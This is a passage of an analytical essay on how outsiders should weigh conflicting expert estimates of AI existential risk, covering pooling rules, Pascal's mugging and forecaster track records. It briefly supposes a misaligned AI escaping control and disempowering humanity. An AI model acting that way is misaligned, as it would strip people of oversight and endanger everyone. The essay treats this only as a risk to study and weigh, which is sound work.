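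His conclusion is correspondingly mild. He compares the situation to living near a nuclear reactor, where the chance of a disastrous failure in his lifetime may be under one in a thousand but he would still want the plant to employ safety engineers. He thinks society should put a non-trivial share of its resources into studying and reducing existential risks, but he narrows that share only by rejecting 0.001% and 99.9%. At his own risk figure of 1%, modest precaution in the running example would lose more than it saves, since halving the risk would prevent an expected loss of only 0.5. That 1% also covers every cause of existential catastrophe, so the risk from AI must be smaller. Chappell's version of the argument supports research and inexpensive safeguards more clearly than it supports anything that would noticeably slow the technology.

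### Yudkowsky and Soares on immature science

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, treat the disagreement as evidence that the field is immature. They observe in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* that experts in a mature technical discipline don't usually disagree this much about how a machine works. They suggest that virtually every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have accepted that a global nuclear war risked catastrophe. By contrast, of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are alarmed and Yann LeCun is dismissive.

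It is often reassuring when a science is immature. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, nobody was close to building an atomic bomb, because building one required understanding how it would work. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is different because companies "grow" their systems by training them, and can make them more powerful without learning how they work. They ask us to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs while still disputing what the bombs would do, a dispute few people would find comforting.

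The comparison persuasively shows that people could build powerful AI without understanding it, but it is weaker evidence that such AI would be dangerous. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and patients were usually better off. However, doctors could learn from one patient at a time, which may not be possible with an AI that escapes control. The bomb example is also unfair to the sceptics. Its doubters offer only scorn, whereas LeCun and the sceptical forecasters have given reasons, including that defences will improve along with capabilities.

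Yudkowsky and Soares say that disagreement doesn't prove their thesis, and they advise outsiders to assess the arguments. They therefore draw a weaker conclusion from the disagreement than Bengio and Chappell do. In their view, it shows only that people shouldn't feel reassured, and the case for stopping needs other arguments.

### What honesty requires

All three versions work only if people report what they think. Suppose a sceptic privately puts the risk at 3% but tells a minister that there is "no real evidence" of danger. The minister will probably take the risk to be close to zero, and will reject a precaution that the sceptic's own estimate supports.

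Pessimistic experts face the same temptation. In a comment on Chappell's essay, one reader noted that people tend either to exaggerate small probabilities or to ignore them, which gives worried experts a public-relations incentive to raise their guesses a little. The reader thought some would call this manipulative and others a helpful nudge. In the running example, raising 1% to 3% would move the listener past the threshold for modest precaution, which the speaker's real opinion doesn't justify. If this became common, outsiders would have reason to discount every pessimistic estimate, including the sincere ones.

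An honest probability estimate includes how firm it is. Bengio gives a range of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman AI, with 95% confidence, and explains that before ChatGPT and GPT-4 he had expected 20 to 100. Readers can see how much one surprise changed his estimate and allow for another. He asks the same honesty of those who see no danger, questioning who could honestly say that major advances are certainly not close.

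Saying there is "no evidence" of a danger can also mislead, because how reassuring that is depends on how hard people have looked. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did. He complains that they treated an unanswered question as a negative answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and a test would catch that ability 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. If the test would catch the ability only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 9%. If nobody runs a test, it stays at 10%.

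Industries have exploited this confusion before. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do so. They find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do more. Producing evidence is a natural first precaution for an outsider who can't settle the dispute, because it is useful whichever side is right.

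By the same rule about evidence, a failure to prove AI safe doesn't prove it dangerous. Bengio argues that with so much at stake, we should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. That is a reasonable standard for dismissing the risk, but applying it to the release of any new system would amount to a ban, because nobody can give strong evidence that a technology will never contribute to a catastrophe. Anyone who wants that ban should argue for it openly and show that its benefits would outweigh its harms.

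Advocates of precaution are most likely to fall short in weighing its downsides. According to the episode description quoted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen has complained that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to address a risk that is far from certain. Bengio accepts that limiting access to powerful AI could restrict freedom, and that any rational decision must weigh the pros and cons, but he sometimes weighs them quickly. He writes that if AI doubled life expectancy at the risk of killing everyone, the bet would not be "worth much". That depends on the size of the risk. Most people would refuse the bet at 20%, but many might accept it at 0.12%, particularly those who are old or ill.

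### Does ignorance make any danger less worrying?

Cowen (2023) also has a more fundamental objection to the argument. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he argues that when we don't know what will happen, we should stop singling out one frightening possibility. Nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era foresaw what would follow, he writes, and nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including the one where AI destroys humanity. Fire and printing did terrible harm as well as good, and we are still glad to have them. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

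Some of the podcast guests whose arguments Koçak and colleagues analysed share part of this view. Two held that AI doom is speculation, so it is illegitimate to put a probability on it. Two others argued that if the danger is centuries away, people today can do little about it and later generations will be better placed to act.

Cowen argues that intelligent people become pessimists because destruction is easy to describe, whereas a future in which many things go tolerably well is complicated, so disaster will seem more likely the longer people discuss the subject. This is plausible, but the best available test, the 2023 adversarial collaboration, doesn't support it. Long discussion barely changed the sceptics' median estimate and lowered the concerned group's.

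Alexander says Cowen commits the "safe uncertainty fallacy" of concluding that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He looks for a better interpretation of Cowen's reasoning and rejects three, which he tests by imagining that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth.

On one interpretation, Cowen is relying on base rates. Things that could wipe out humanity have almost never done so, and we need strong evidence to expect otherwise. But nobody has a record of alien starships, and the base rate for AI depends on what we compare it to. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. We can't work out from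 our uncertainty alone which list AI belongs on. Chappell would give some weight to both, and even a small weight on the second produces a risk well above zero.

Alternatively, Cowen might be counting possibilities. If the aliens could do a hundred things and killing us is one of them, the risk would be 1%. But this answer depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. A person could lower the risk by listing fifty more peaceful missions, without learning anything about the aliens. The remaining interpretation is that he gives an unproved danger a probability of zero, which is the same mistake the doctors made.

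Alexander is right about all three, but his own alternative has a similar weakness. He says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That person would then have to give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little". At most one of these can be true, yet the probabilities add up to 150%. Pure ignorance doesn't support any particular number. The argument from disagreement is better than an argument from ignorance because its numbers come from people who have studied the question. Alexander's own estimate of 33% also comes from long study of the arguments.

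The part of Cowen's case that survives is his claim that no one can choose to keep the world as it is. He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so a country that holds AI back also faces an unpredictable future, perhaps without AI's help against other existential risks and with China in the lead. If he is right, radical uncertainty is as much a problem for delaying AI as for advancing it.

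In the running example, the pessimist, who puts the risk from AI at 20%, expects a loss of 10 from long delay and 11 from modest precaution. Suppose that delay also raises the chance of another catastrophe of the same size, such as a war or a reckless project by a rival. An increase of just over one percentage point would make modest precaution the better choice even for the pessimist, and an increase of more than ten points would make delay worse than doing nothing.

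This interpretation challenges the argument's step 4 for measures that would change the course of the technology, but not for many others. Like Bengio, Cowen supports research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and he has funded some of it. He is also less agnostic than he claims, since he expects the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms considerably and is confident that no international agreement is possible. Those are forecasts about a radically uncertain future, and they need the same kind of support as the pessimists' forecasts.

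### Pascal's mugging

A different worry is that the argument could justify too much precaution, because even a tiny chance of preventing a large enough loss may seem to outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that a chance of infinite happiness made it rational to believe in God.

Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), where he noted that a very short description can specify an enormous number. In up-arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high. If a claim loses credibility only in proportion to its complexity, a liar can increase the promised reward far faster than the claim's credibility falls.

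*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 days, and the contents of the wallet are worth one day to Pascal. He always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

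*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour's sequel about existential risk, tells the story without magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a plague, and that buying one more pint will keep the only vaccine laboratory open. The descendant puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and the chance that the pint would help at one in a million, which makes the chance of both one in a quadrillion. But if humanity survives, 10 quadrillion people may live in the future, so the pint saves ten lives on average. The problem extends to ordinary choices, which all have some tiny effect on humanity's survival. Driving to one shop rather than another could cause a collision with a diplomat on the way to sign a peace treaty, and a strict maximiser of expected value would have to choose where to buy groceries based on such effects.

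The argument for AI precaution would have the same structure as the stranger's argument if it needed only a nonzero probability of a sufficiently terrible loss. The usual reply is that an AI catastrophe is far more likely than the stranger's story. The median expert in the 2026 panel put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, which is 50 trillion times the chance that the stranger's story is true, and few people would think it foolish to insure against a 5% risk of disaster.

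Lewis (2023) argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that risks above about one in a million don't normally count as Pascal's muggings, because people routinely and sensibly guard against them. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, yet pilots rehearse for it and airliners can land safely with one engine out. The chance that an asteroid large enough to destroy civilisation will hit the Earth is perhaps one in a million per century, or even less, and most people are glad that astronomers look for one. The optimist's 0.12% is 1,200 times one in a million, so it would be wrong to dismiss it as a mugging.

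Still, the reply is weaker when the risk is 0.12% than when it is 5%. It shows that the risk should be counted, but at 0.12% the cost of precaution often exceeds the expected benefit. Modest precaution would prevent an expected loss of 0.06 at a cost of 1. To reverse the result, the value at stake would have to be about 17 times larger. An advocate could make it that large by counting all the people who might live over the next billion years, but then the argument would depend mainly on the size of the stakes, as the mugger's does. Lewis accepts that, other things being equal, a precaution is many times less promising when the risk is many times smaller.

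The numbers also differ in quality. Airlines know how often engines fail because they have records of millions of flights. A forecaster who says 0.12% about AI has no comparable records, and might have said 0.01% on another day, with no way to show which estimate was better. When probabilities are this low, an error too small to notice could change the estimate tenfold.

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) argues that we should look at the probability that a precaution makes the difference, not the probability of disaster. Imagine that a coin toss will decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The danger is 50%, but the chance that handing it over will help is still minuscule. Modest precaution about AI halves the risk, so the probability that it makes the difference is 10% according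 to the pessimist and 0.06% according to the optimist. The probability is far lower for one person deciding whether to work on AI safety.

In a comment on the same post, a reader objected that the dispute is often about what the world should do, and that people don't judge other problems by the effect of one person's contribution. Lewis shows why this matters with a rough estimate that crossing a road without looking adds about eight in a million to the chance of injury. Someone who took a risk that small every day for 80 years would have roughly a one-in-five chance of being hurt. It is better to assess a worthwhile policy as a whole, because dividing it into thousands of small actions can make each look negligible. A government choosing a testing regime should use the 10% or the 0.06%, not a single inspector's tiny share.

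Besides size, insurance and a mugging differ in how much reason there is to think that a precaution will reduce the risk. When Pascal's descendant hears that his choice of shop might doom humanity, he invents an equally far-fetched story about the other shop. The mugger correctly answers that the two stories are unlikely to cancel exactly, but neither of them has any idea which shop is safer. A pilot who practises landing with one engine, by contrast, has good reason to think that practice helps. AI precautions fall between these cases. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is quite likely to reduce risk, but it is much harder to predict whether delaying one country's companies would reduce risk or increase it.

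### A direction without an amount

The argument from disagreement is needed only for precautions that the optimist in the running example would reject as too burdensome. If the outsider gives the pessimist's view any weight above zero, they will accept a greater burden than the optimist would.

How much more precaution society should take depends on the weight given to the pessimist. An outsider who gives the pessimist a one-in-a-hundred weight would value halving the risk at 0.16, while one who splits the weight evenly would value it at about 5, roughly thirty times as much. Both outsiders accept every step of the argument and conclude that society should take more precaution than the optimist recommends, but the first would reject modest precaution and the second would gladly accept it.

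The argument also doesn't show that AI should take priority over other dangers. Five of the podcast guests in the study by Koçak and colleagues thought that threats such as nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pathogens were more credible than an AI takeover. A person could agree with them, spend most of the available money on preventing pandemics, and still accept that some should go to AI safety.

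## How much weight to give each side

An outsider who can't choose between the optimist's 0.12% and the pessimist's 20% still needs a single estimate to compare with the break-even probability, unless their decision rule doesn't require one. The usual approach is to weight the two estimates and combine them. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two equally able people reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

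### Disagreement between peers

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out in your head that everyone owes $43. A friend who is as good at arithmetic as you, and looked at the bill as carefully, gets $45. Christensen argues that you should become much less sure of your answer, and about as confident in your friend's as in your own, because one of you has made a mistake and you have no reason to think it was your friend. This position, called conciliationism, has limits. If your friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, you could dismiss the answer without redoing the sum. Neither 0.12% nor 20% can be ruled out by such an obvious check.

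In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view, a strict form of conciliationism that requires you to give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. He considers the alternative absurd. If you assumed that your friend had probably made the mistake every time the two of you calculated a bill differently, you would conclude after a hundred disputes that you were much better at arithmetic, even though nobody had checked a single bill.

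The equal weight view seems to have its own absurd consequence, that we should suspend judgment on almost every interesting question, since intelligent people disagree about nearly all of them. Elga denies that this follows, because people who disagree about a tangled moral or political question usually disagree about many related ones too, so they may not regard each other as peers on that subject. The AI dispute is similarly tangled. Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether AI will have goals of its own and how far to trust a long theoretical argument, so each side could give the other less weight because of what it sees as errors on these questions.

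Conciliationists usually hold that you must judge other people's credentials independently of your own reasoning about the disputed question, because otherwise it would be too easy to dismiss an opponent. Christensen (2011) defends this requirement in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*. On this view, a pessimist may give a sceptic's opinion less weight because of the sceptic's poor forecasting record, but not merely because the sceptic finds the pessimist's argument unconvincing. Similarly, an optimist may not discount safety researchers just because they are alarmed.

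Other philosophers think conciliation goes too far. On a "steadfast" view, a person who has reasoned correctly can keep their conclusion even when an equally able person disagrees. If each diner owes $43, the bill supports that answer whatever the friend says. The total evidence view is a compromise that counts both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, but one expert says 20% and another says 80%. Both should move to 50% on the equal weight view, but on the total evidence view they should end up closer to 20% because the original evidence still counts. If many people independently reached the same answer, though, their agreement could outweigh anyone's own reading of the evidence.

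The steadfast view offers little help to an outsider who has to defer to someone, because they have no conclusion of their own to keep. The total evidence view gives them a reason to read the arguments as well as the numbers, and to give more weight to the side that argues better. Elga extends the equal weight view to advisers who are better or worse judges than oneself, and he calls an adviser one defers to completely a "guru". The outsider in the AI dispute has two possible gurus and doesn't know which one to defer to.

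### Linear and geometric pooling

"Equal weight" is imprecise. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, find that several obvious ways of turning it into a formula are untenable. Forecasters mostly use one of two rules, and in the running example the decision depends on which one is used.

Linear pooling is a weighted average of the probabilities. If the pessimist gets a weight of *w* and the optimist gets the rest,

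pooled probability = *w* × pessimist's probability + (1 − *w*) × optimist's probability.

If both sides get equal weight, the optimists' estimate of 0.12% and the pessimists' estimate of 20% average to a risk of 10.06%. Modest precaution halves that risk, which prevents an expected loss of 5.03. The precaution itself causes a loss of 1, so its net benefit is 4.03.

Geometric pooling uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The formula is

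pooled odds = (pessimist's odds)^*w* × (optimist's odds)^(1 − *w*).

The pessimist's odds are 1 to 4 and the optimist's are about 1 to 832. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of their product, about 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.70%. Modest precaution then prevents an expected loss of 0.85, so its net value is −0.15. Two outsiders who trust both experts equally could still make opposite choices if they combine the estimates differently.

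The rules give such different results because linear pooling is barely affected by how low the low estimate is, while geometric pooling is very sensitive to it. If the optimist's estimate were a hundred times lower, at 0.0012%, the linear result would only fall from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the geometric result would fall to about 0.17%. This sensitivity is also a weakness, since a single expert who says exactly zero would reduce the geometric result to zero however many others disagreed.

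### When each rule is right

On a hypothetical street of 1,000 houses, a careful electrician wired half, leaving each with a 0.12% chance of catching fire, and a careless one wired the rest, leaving each with a 20% chance. Nobody knows who wired which house. About 101 houses will burn, so each owner faces a 10.06% risk, and an insurer who set premiums for a 1.70% risk would soon go bankrupt.

Linear pooling is right for the AI dispute if, as in the street example, one expert's model of the world is correct and the outsider can't tell which. Each expert's weight is then the outsider's credence that the expert's model is correct, and averaging the experts' probabilities with those weights follows from the ordinary rules of probability.

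Geometric pooling suits cases where neither expert has the correct model and both give noisy estimates of the single answer that the evidence supports. Suppose two inspectors examine the wiring of the same house, and each misjudges the odds of a fire by a random factor, which is as likely to make them ten times too high as ten times too low. If one reports 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 10, a sensible guess is 1 in 100, because errors of this kind tend to cancel when we multiply the two estimates and take the square root.

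Neither rule works when the experts hold separate pieces of evidence. If two people both start at 1%, and each independently discovers something that raises their estimate to 5%, someone who knew both facts should be at about 22%, but any average of the two estimates is 5%. This probably matters little for the optimist and the pessimist, who come from groups that spent weeks exchanging their evidence.

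Geometric pooling has a technical advantage over linear pooling because it gives the same result whether you combine the experts' estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, objects that on Elga's account it can matter whether you give weight to a peer before or after learning something new. Linear pooling has the same problem. Take an incident that is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who averages the two experts' estimates and then accounts for the incident goes from 10.06% to 25.1%. If the experts account for it first, they move to 0.36% and 42.9%, which average 21.6%. Geometric pooling gives 4.9% in either order.

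However, the discrepancy in linear pooling disappears if the weights are updated too. The pessimist thought the incident more likely than the optimist did, and so made the better prediction. Someone who started with equal weights should now give the pessimist a weight of 58%, which brings the second calculation to 25.1% as well. Linear pooling is therefore consistent as long as people who predict events better get more weight.

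Geometric pooling also has a problem when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that AI greatly improves life, 5% that it changes little and 5% that it causes a catastrophe, while another gives 5%, 5% and 90%. Pooling the odds of each outcome separately gives 41%, 5% and 41%, which add up to only 87%. We can scale these up to 100%, but then the probability of catastrophe depends on how finely we divided the alternatives.

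The more important objection is that if the pooled figure is only a best guess at the right odds, the outsider should allow for its being wrong. One way is to draw a bell curve of possible answers (on a logarithmic scale of odds) centred on 1.70%, with 0.12% and 20% each one standard deviation from the centre. The average probability over this curve is about 10%, almost the same as the linear result, because the high values raise the average far more than the low values reduce it. An outsider can act on a figure near 1.70% only if they think combining the two estimates has removed most of the doubt. A 170-fold disagreement gives little reason to think that, so linear pooling seems the better default for this decision.

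### Bates's argument for 1.6%

The best-known argument for a low pooled figure is *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay Bates wrote for a contest run by a charitable fund. Bates, who has a background in health economics, asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each of six steps was. All six would have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause an existential catastrophe. The steps include people having strong incentives to build such systems, aligned AI being much harder to build than misaligned AI, and a misaligned system gaining enough power to disempower humanity. The typical answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gives a risk of 18.7%.

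Bates thought this calculation hid how uncertain people were. A computer drew one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplied the answers, repeating this thousands of times to produce a range of possible "worlds". The risk was below 3% in more than half of them, because one low answer makes the product small however high the others are. If four answers are 60% and one is 10%, the risk is at most 1.3%, even if the sixth answer is 100%. The geometric mean of the odds across all the worlds was equivalent to a risk of about 1.6%.

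The probability to act on is the ordinary average over all the simulated worlds, which is 9.65%. We don't know which of these worlds we live in, and someone who doesn't know which house on the street they live in should likewise use the ordinary average. At 9.65%, modest precaution in the running example is worth about +3.8, whereas at 1.6% it would be worth −0.2. The overall risk can't be as low as 1.6%, because 7.6% of worlds in the same simulation had a risk above 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points (0.076 × 35%).

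Drawing each answer separately also creates imaginary respondents who are optimistic about one step and pessimistic about the next. Real people tend to be optimistic or pessimistic about every step, as in Bengio's poll, and mixing answers from different people lowers the average risk.

The result also depends on the assumption that catastrophe requires six things to go wrong. If survival instead required six things to go right, each with a probability of 60%, the chance of survival would be under 5%. Bates acknowledges that the result holds only under quite specific assumptions about how the risk is structured. Neither structure is obviously correct, and anyone unsure between them should give some weight to both.

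Bates's broader point, that an average can hide a wide range of possible risks, is right and useful. If the real risk is probably either very low or very high, finding out which could be worth a lot, and Bates recommends that funders spend much more on it. Bates still thinks that most precautions that were cost-effective before the argument are cost-effective after it, and compares 1.6% to the risk of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger, which would make most people think very hard before agreeing.

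### How much weight changes the decision

Under linear pooling, modest precaution is the best of the three options in the running example whenever the pessimist's weight is between 9.5% and about 87%. The pooled risk is 0.12% plus 19.88 percentage points times that weight. Modest precaution becomes better than no precaution when the pooled risk reaches 2%, at the lower weight, and long delay becomes better still when it reaches 17.5%, at the higher one. An outsider who gives the pessimist a 20% chance of being right should therefore act in the same way as one who gives an 80% chance.

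Under geometric pooling, the range is 53% to 97%, so someone using it has to give the pessimist slightly more weight than the optimist before taking even modest precaution.

These ranges depend heavily on invented costs. The next table changes the cost of modest precaution and leaves everything else in the example alone.

| Cost of modest precaution | Pessimist's weight for which it is the best option, linear pooling | Same, geometric pooling |
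|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% to 94% | 40% to 99% |
| 1 | 9.5% to 87% | 53% to 97% |
| 2 | 20% to 75% | 66% to 93% |
| 4 | 40% to 50% | 80% to 85% |

Once the burden of modest precaution exceeds about 4.4, it is never the best option, because anyone worried enough to accept that burden should prefer long delay, which has a burden of 8. Effectiveness matters too. If modest precaution had a burden of 1 but removed only a quarter of the risk, it would be the best option for weights from about 20% to 54% under linear pooling. Despite these changes, a light and reasonably effective precaution is still the best choice over a wide range of weights, while a burdensome one requires much more confidence in the pessimist.

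The choice of experts matters as much as the weights. In the running example, the organisers recruited the pessimists for being worried. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. The average of the two is only 1.69%. With those figures, modest precaution is worthwhile only if an outsider gives the experts at least 62% of the weight.

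For the original pair and a cost of 1, though, anyone who pools linearly and rejects modest precaution must be more than 90% confident that the optimist's model is right. An outsider could try to justify such unequal weights by pointing to the two sides' forecasting records, expertise or motives.

### Accuracy on questions that have been settled

On the tournament's settled questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to rule out chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But the individual forecasters couldn't beat simple formulas based on no change or on a continuation of the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation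 more accurate than the typical individual's, which is some evidence for combining opinions instead of trying to pick the best expert.

On AI, the experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters'. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the Olympiad and three tests of AI ability, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

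Under the rule that better predictions earn more weight, an outsider who started with equal weights should give the experts 79% after the Olympiad alone, since 8.6 is 79% of 8.6 plus 2.3. Applying the same calculation to all four results would give them over 98%. But that counts the same evidence four times, because all four results came from AI progressing faster than expected. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The median expert forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50, so the experts, who had been closer on AI, were further off on hydrogen.

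The surprises in mathematics have continued. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues asked their panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of the seven problems carries a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance, a quarter of the panel gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. AI solved one in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checkable proof, found by one of the company's internal systems, that the equations describing fluid motion can break down.

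The timing suggests that the panel expected slower progress, although a 60% forecast that comes true isn't a mistake. If the median expert had spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040, about 5% would have fallen before the end of September 2026. Other forecasters expected even slower progress. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd, who is also on the panel, had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

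Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student days. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on AI tests, too low on companies' revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters have therefore done worse at predicting what AI can do than at predicting how quickly it will change the economy. This somewhat supports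 the optimists, because much of their case is about how AI will affect society and how society will respond.

### Why accuracy about progress may not carry over to catastrophe

The most accurate participants in the tournament disagreed about the long-term risks, which is some reason to doubt that good forecasters of AI progress are also good judges of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlation between accuracy and the estimates for each long-term risk was close to zero. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute hopes to learn what the panel members who best forecast AI progress believe about other topics. Even a clear pattern in their beliefs would not settle whether skill at forecasting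 AI progress applies to those topics.

One reason for doubt is that AI progress is only one step towards a catastrophe. The imaginary optimist in Bengio's poll gave affordable superhuman AI within ten years a 20% chance. If that rose to 100%, the optimist's final risk estimate would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.5%, and modest precaution in the running example would still not be worth taking. The estimate is low mainly because the optimist thinks that AI is unlikely to acquire dangerous goals and that defences would probably hold, and mathematics contests don't test those beliefs.

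The real panel's answers follow the same pattern. Learning that progress will be rapid would double the median expert's estimate for 2100, from 5% to 10%, but that change is far smaller than the 170-fold gap between the optimist and the pessimist.

Forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to score. The usual method is to define an outcome, set a deadline and wait, which Harford notes is unsatisfactory when the outcome is everyone's death. He suggests that smaller, observable disasters might tell us something about larger ones. But they can help show which side is more accurate only if the two sides predict them differently. Experts and superforecasters gave similar chances of a major harm caused by AI by 2050, 62% and 70% respectively. If it happened, someone who had weighted the two groups equally would raise the superforecasters' weight only from 50% to 53%.

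It is also unclear how far the skill of AI forecasters extends. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones. Questions about an unprecedented event decades away are very far from traditional.

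The experts' better record on AI is therefore a fair reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but a weak reason to prefer the experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe. It does not support giving the pessimist a weight below 9.5%.

### Expertise, incentives and shared opinions

Experts' views usually deserve more weight because experts have learned from evidence that others lack. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel explains why expertise may matter less in judging the risk from advanced AI. Climate scientists can test their models against past temperatures, but people who study misaligned AI have to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of present systems that may differ greatly from later ones. When evidence can't change people's views much, their conclusions depend mostly on their starting views. Garfinkel thinks that some people start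 near 50% and look for reasons to go lower, while others, himself included, start low and wait for an argument to go higher. Experts' extra years of study may not help an outsider judge which starting point is right.

Garfinkel also observes that people who study existential risks worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. He suggests that someone hearing of a new risk might reasonably start with an estimate of 10% and expect a 90% chance that understanding it better would make them less worried. For instance, they might expect a 90% chance of their estimate falling to 1% and a 10% chance of it rising to 91%, which averages 10%. If they never come to understand the risk better, their estimate stays at 10%. A high estimate can therefore persist among experts who have found no strong evidence of danger, though this doesn't make their worry irrational.

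Motives may also be a reason to discount an opinion. Harford notes that people often make forecasts to attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had an unremarkable method but advertised his successes heavily. In the AI debate, motives can bias opinions toward either alarm or reassurance. A company may gain investors by calling its technology immensely powerful, but may lose customers or invite regulation by calling it deadly. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously, while researchers in industry have a stake in the belief that their work is harmless.

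A forecast isn't necessarily wrong because the forecaster has an obvious motive for making it. The leaders of AI companies benefit when people expect rapid progress, yet in Todd's comparison their forecasts were closer to the truth than those of superforecasters, who had much less to gain. In the tournament, rewards for accuracy didn't lead the two sides to agree. It makes sense to give less weight to people who have both a strong motive and no forecasting record, but each side includes some of them, so this gives little reason to favour either.

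A large number of people on one side is less impressive than it looks, because people with the same training who read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* opinions are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, they carry as much information as

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, eleven pessimists are worth fewer than two independent ones, and a thousand are still worth only about two. The same applies to eleven superforecasters who all reason from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. An outsider should therefore set the weights by the quality of a few distinct lines of reasoning, and a new survey showing that another thousand people share one side's view should change them very little.

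## Deciding when no single probability can be defended

Weighting the optimist's and pessimist's estimates is worthwhile only if both contain information about the risk. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such estimates contain too little for governments to act on. They object to using forecasts to justify laws, but not to forecasting as research or as a guide for companies.

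### The case against the forecasts

People usually defend a probability by pointing to past cases. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have suggested reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

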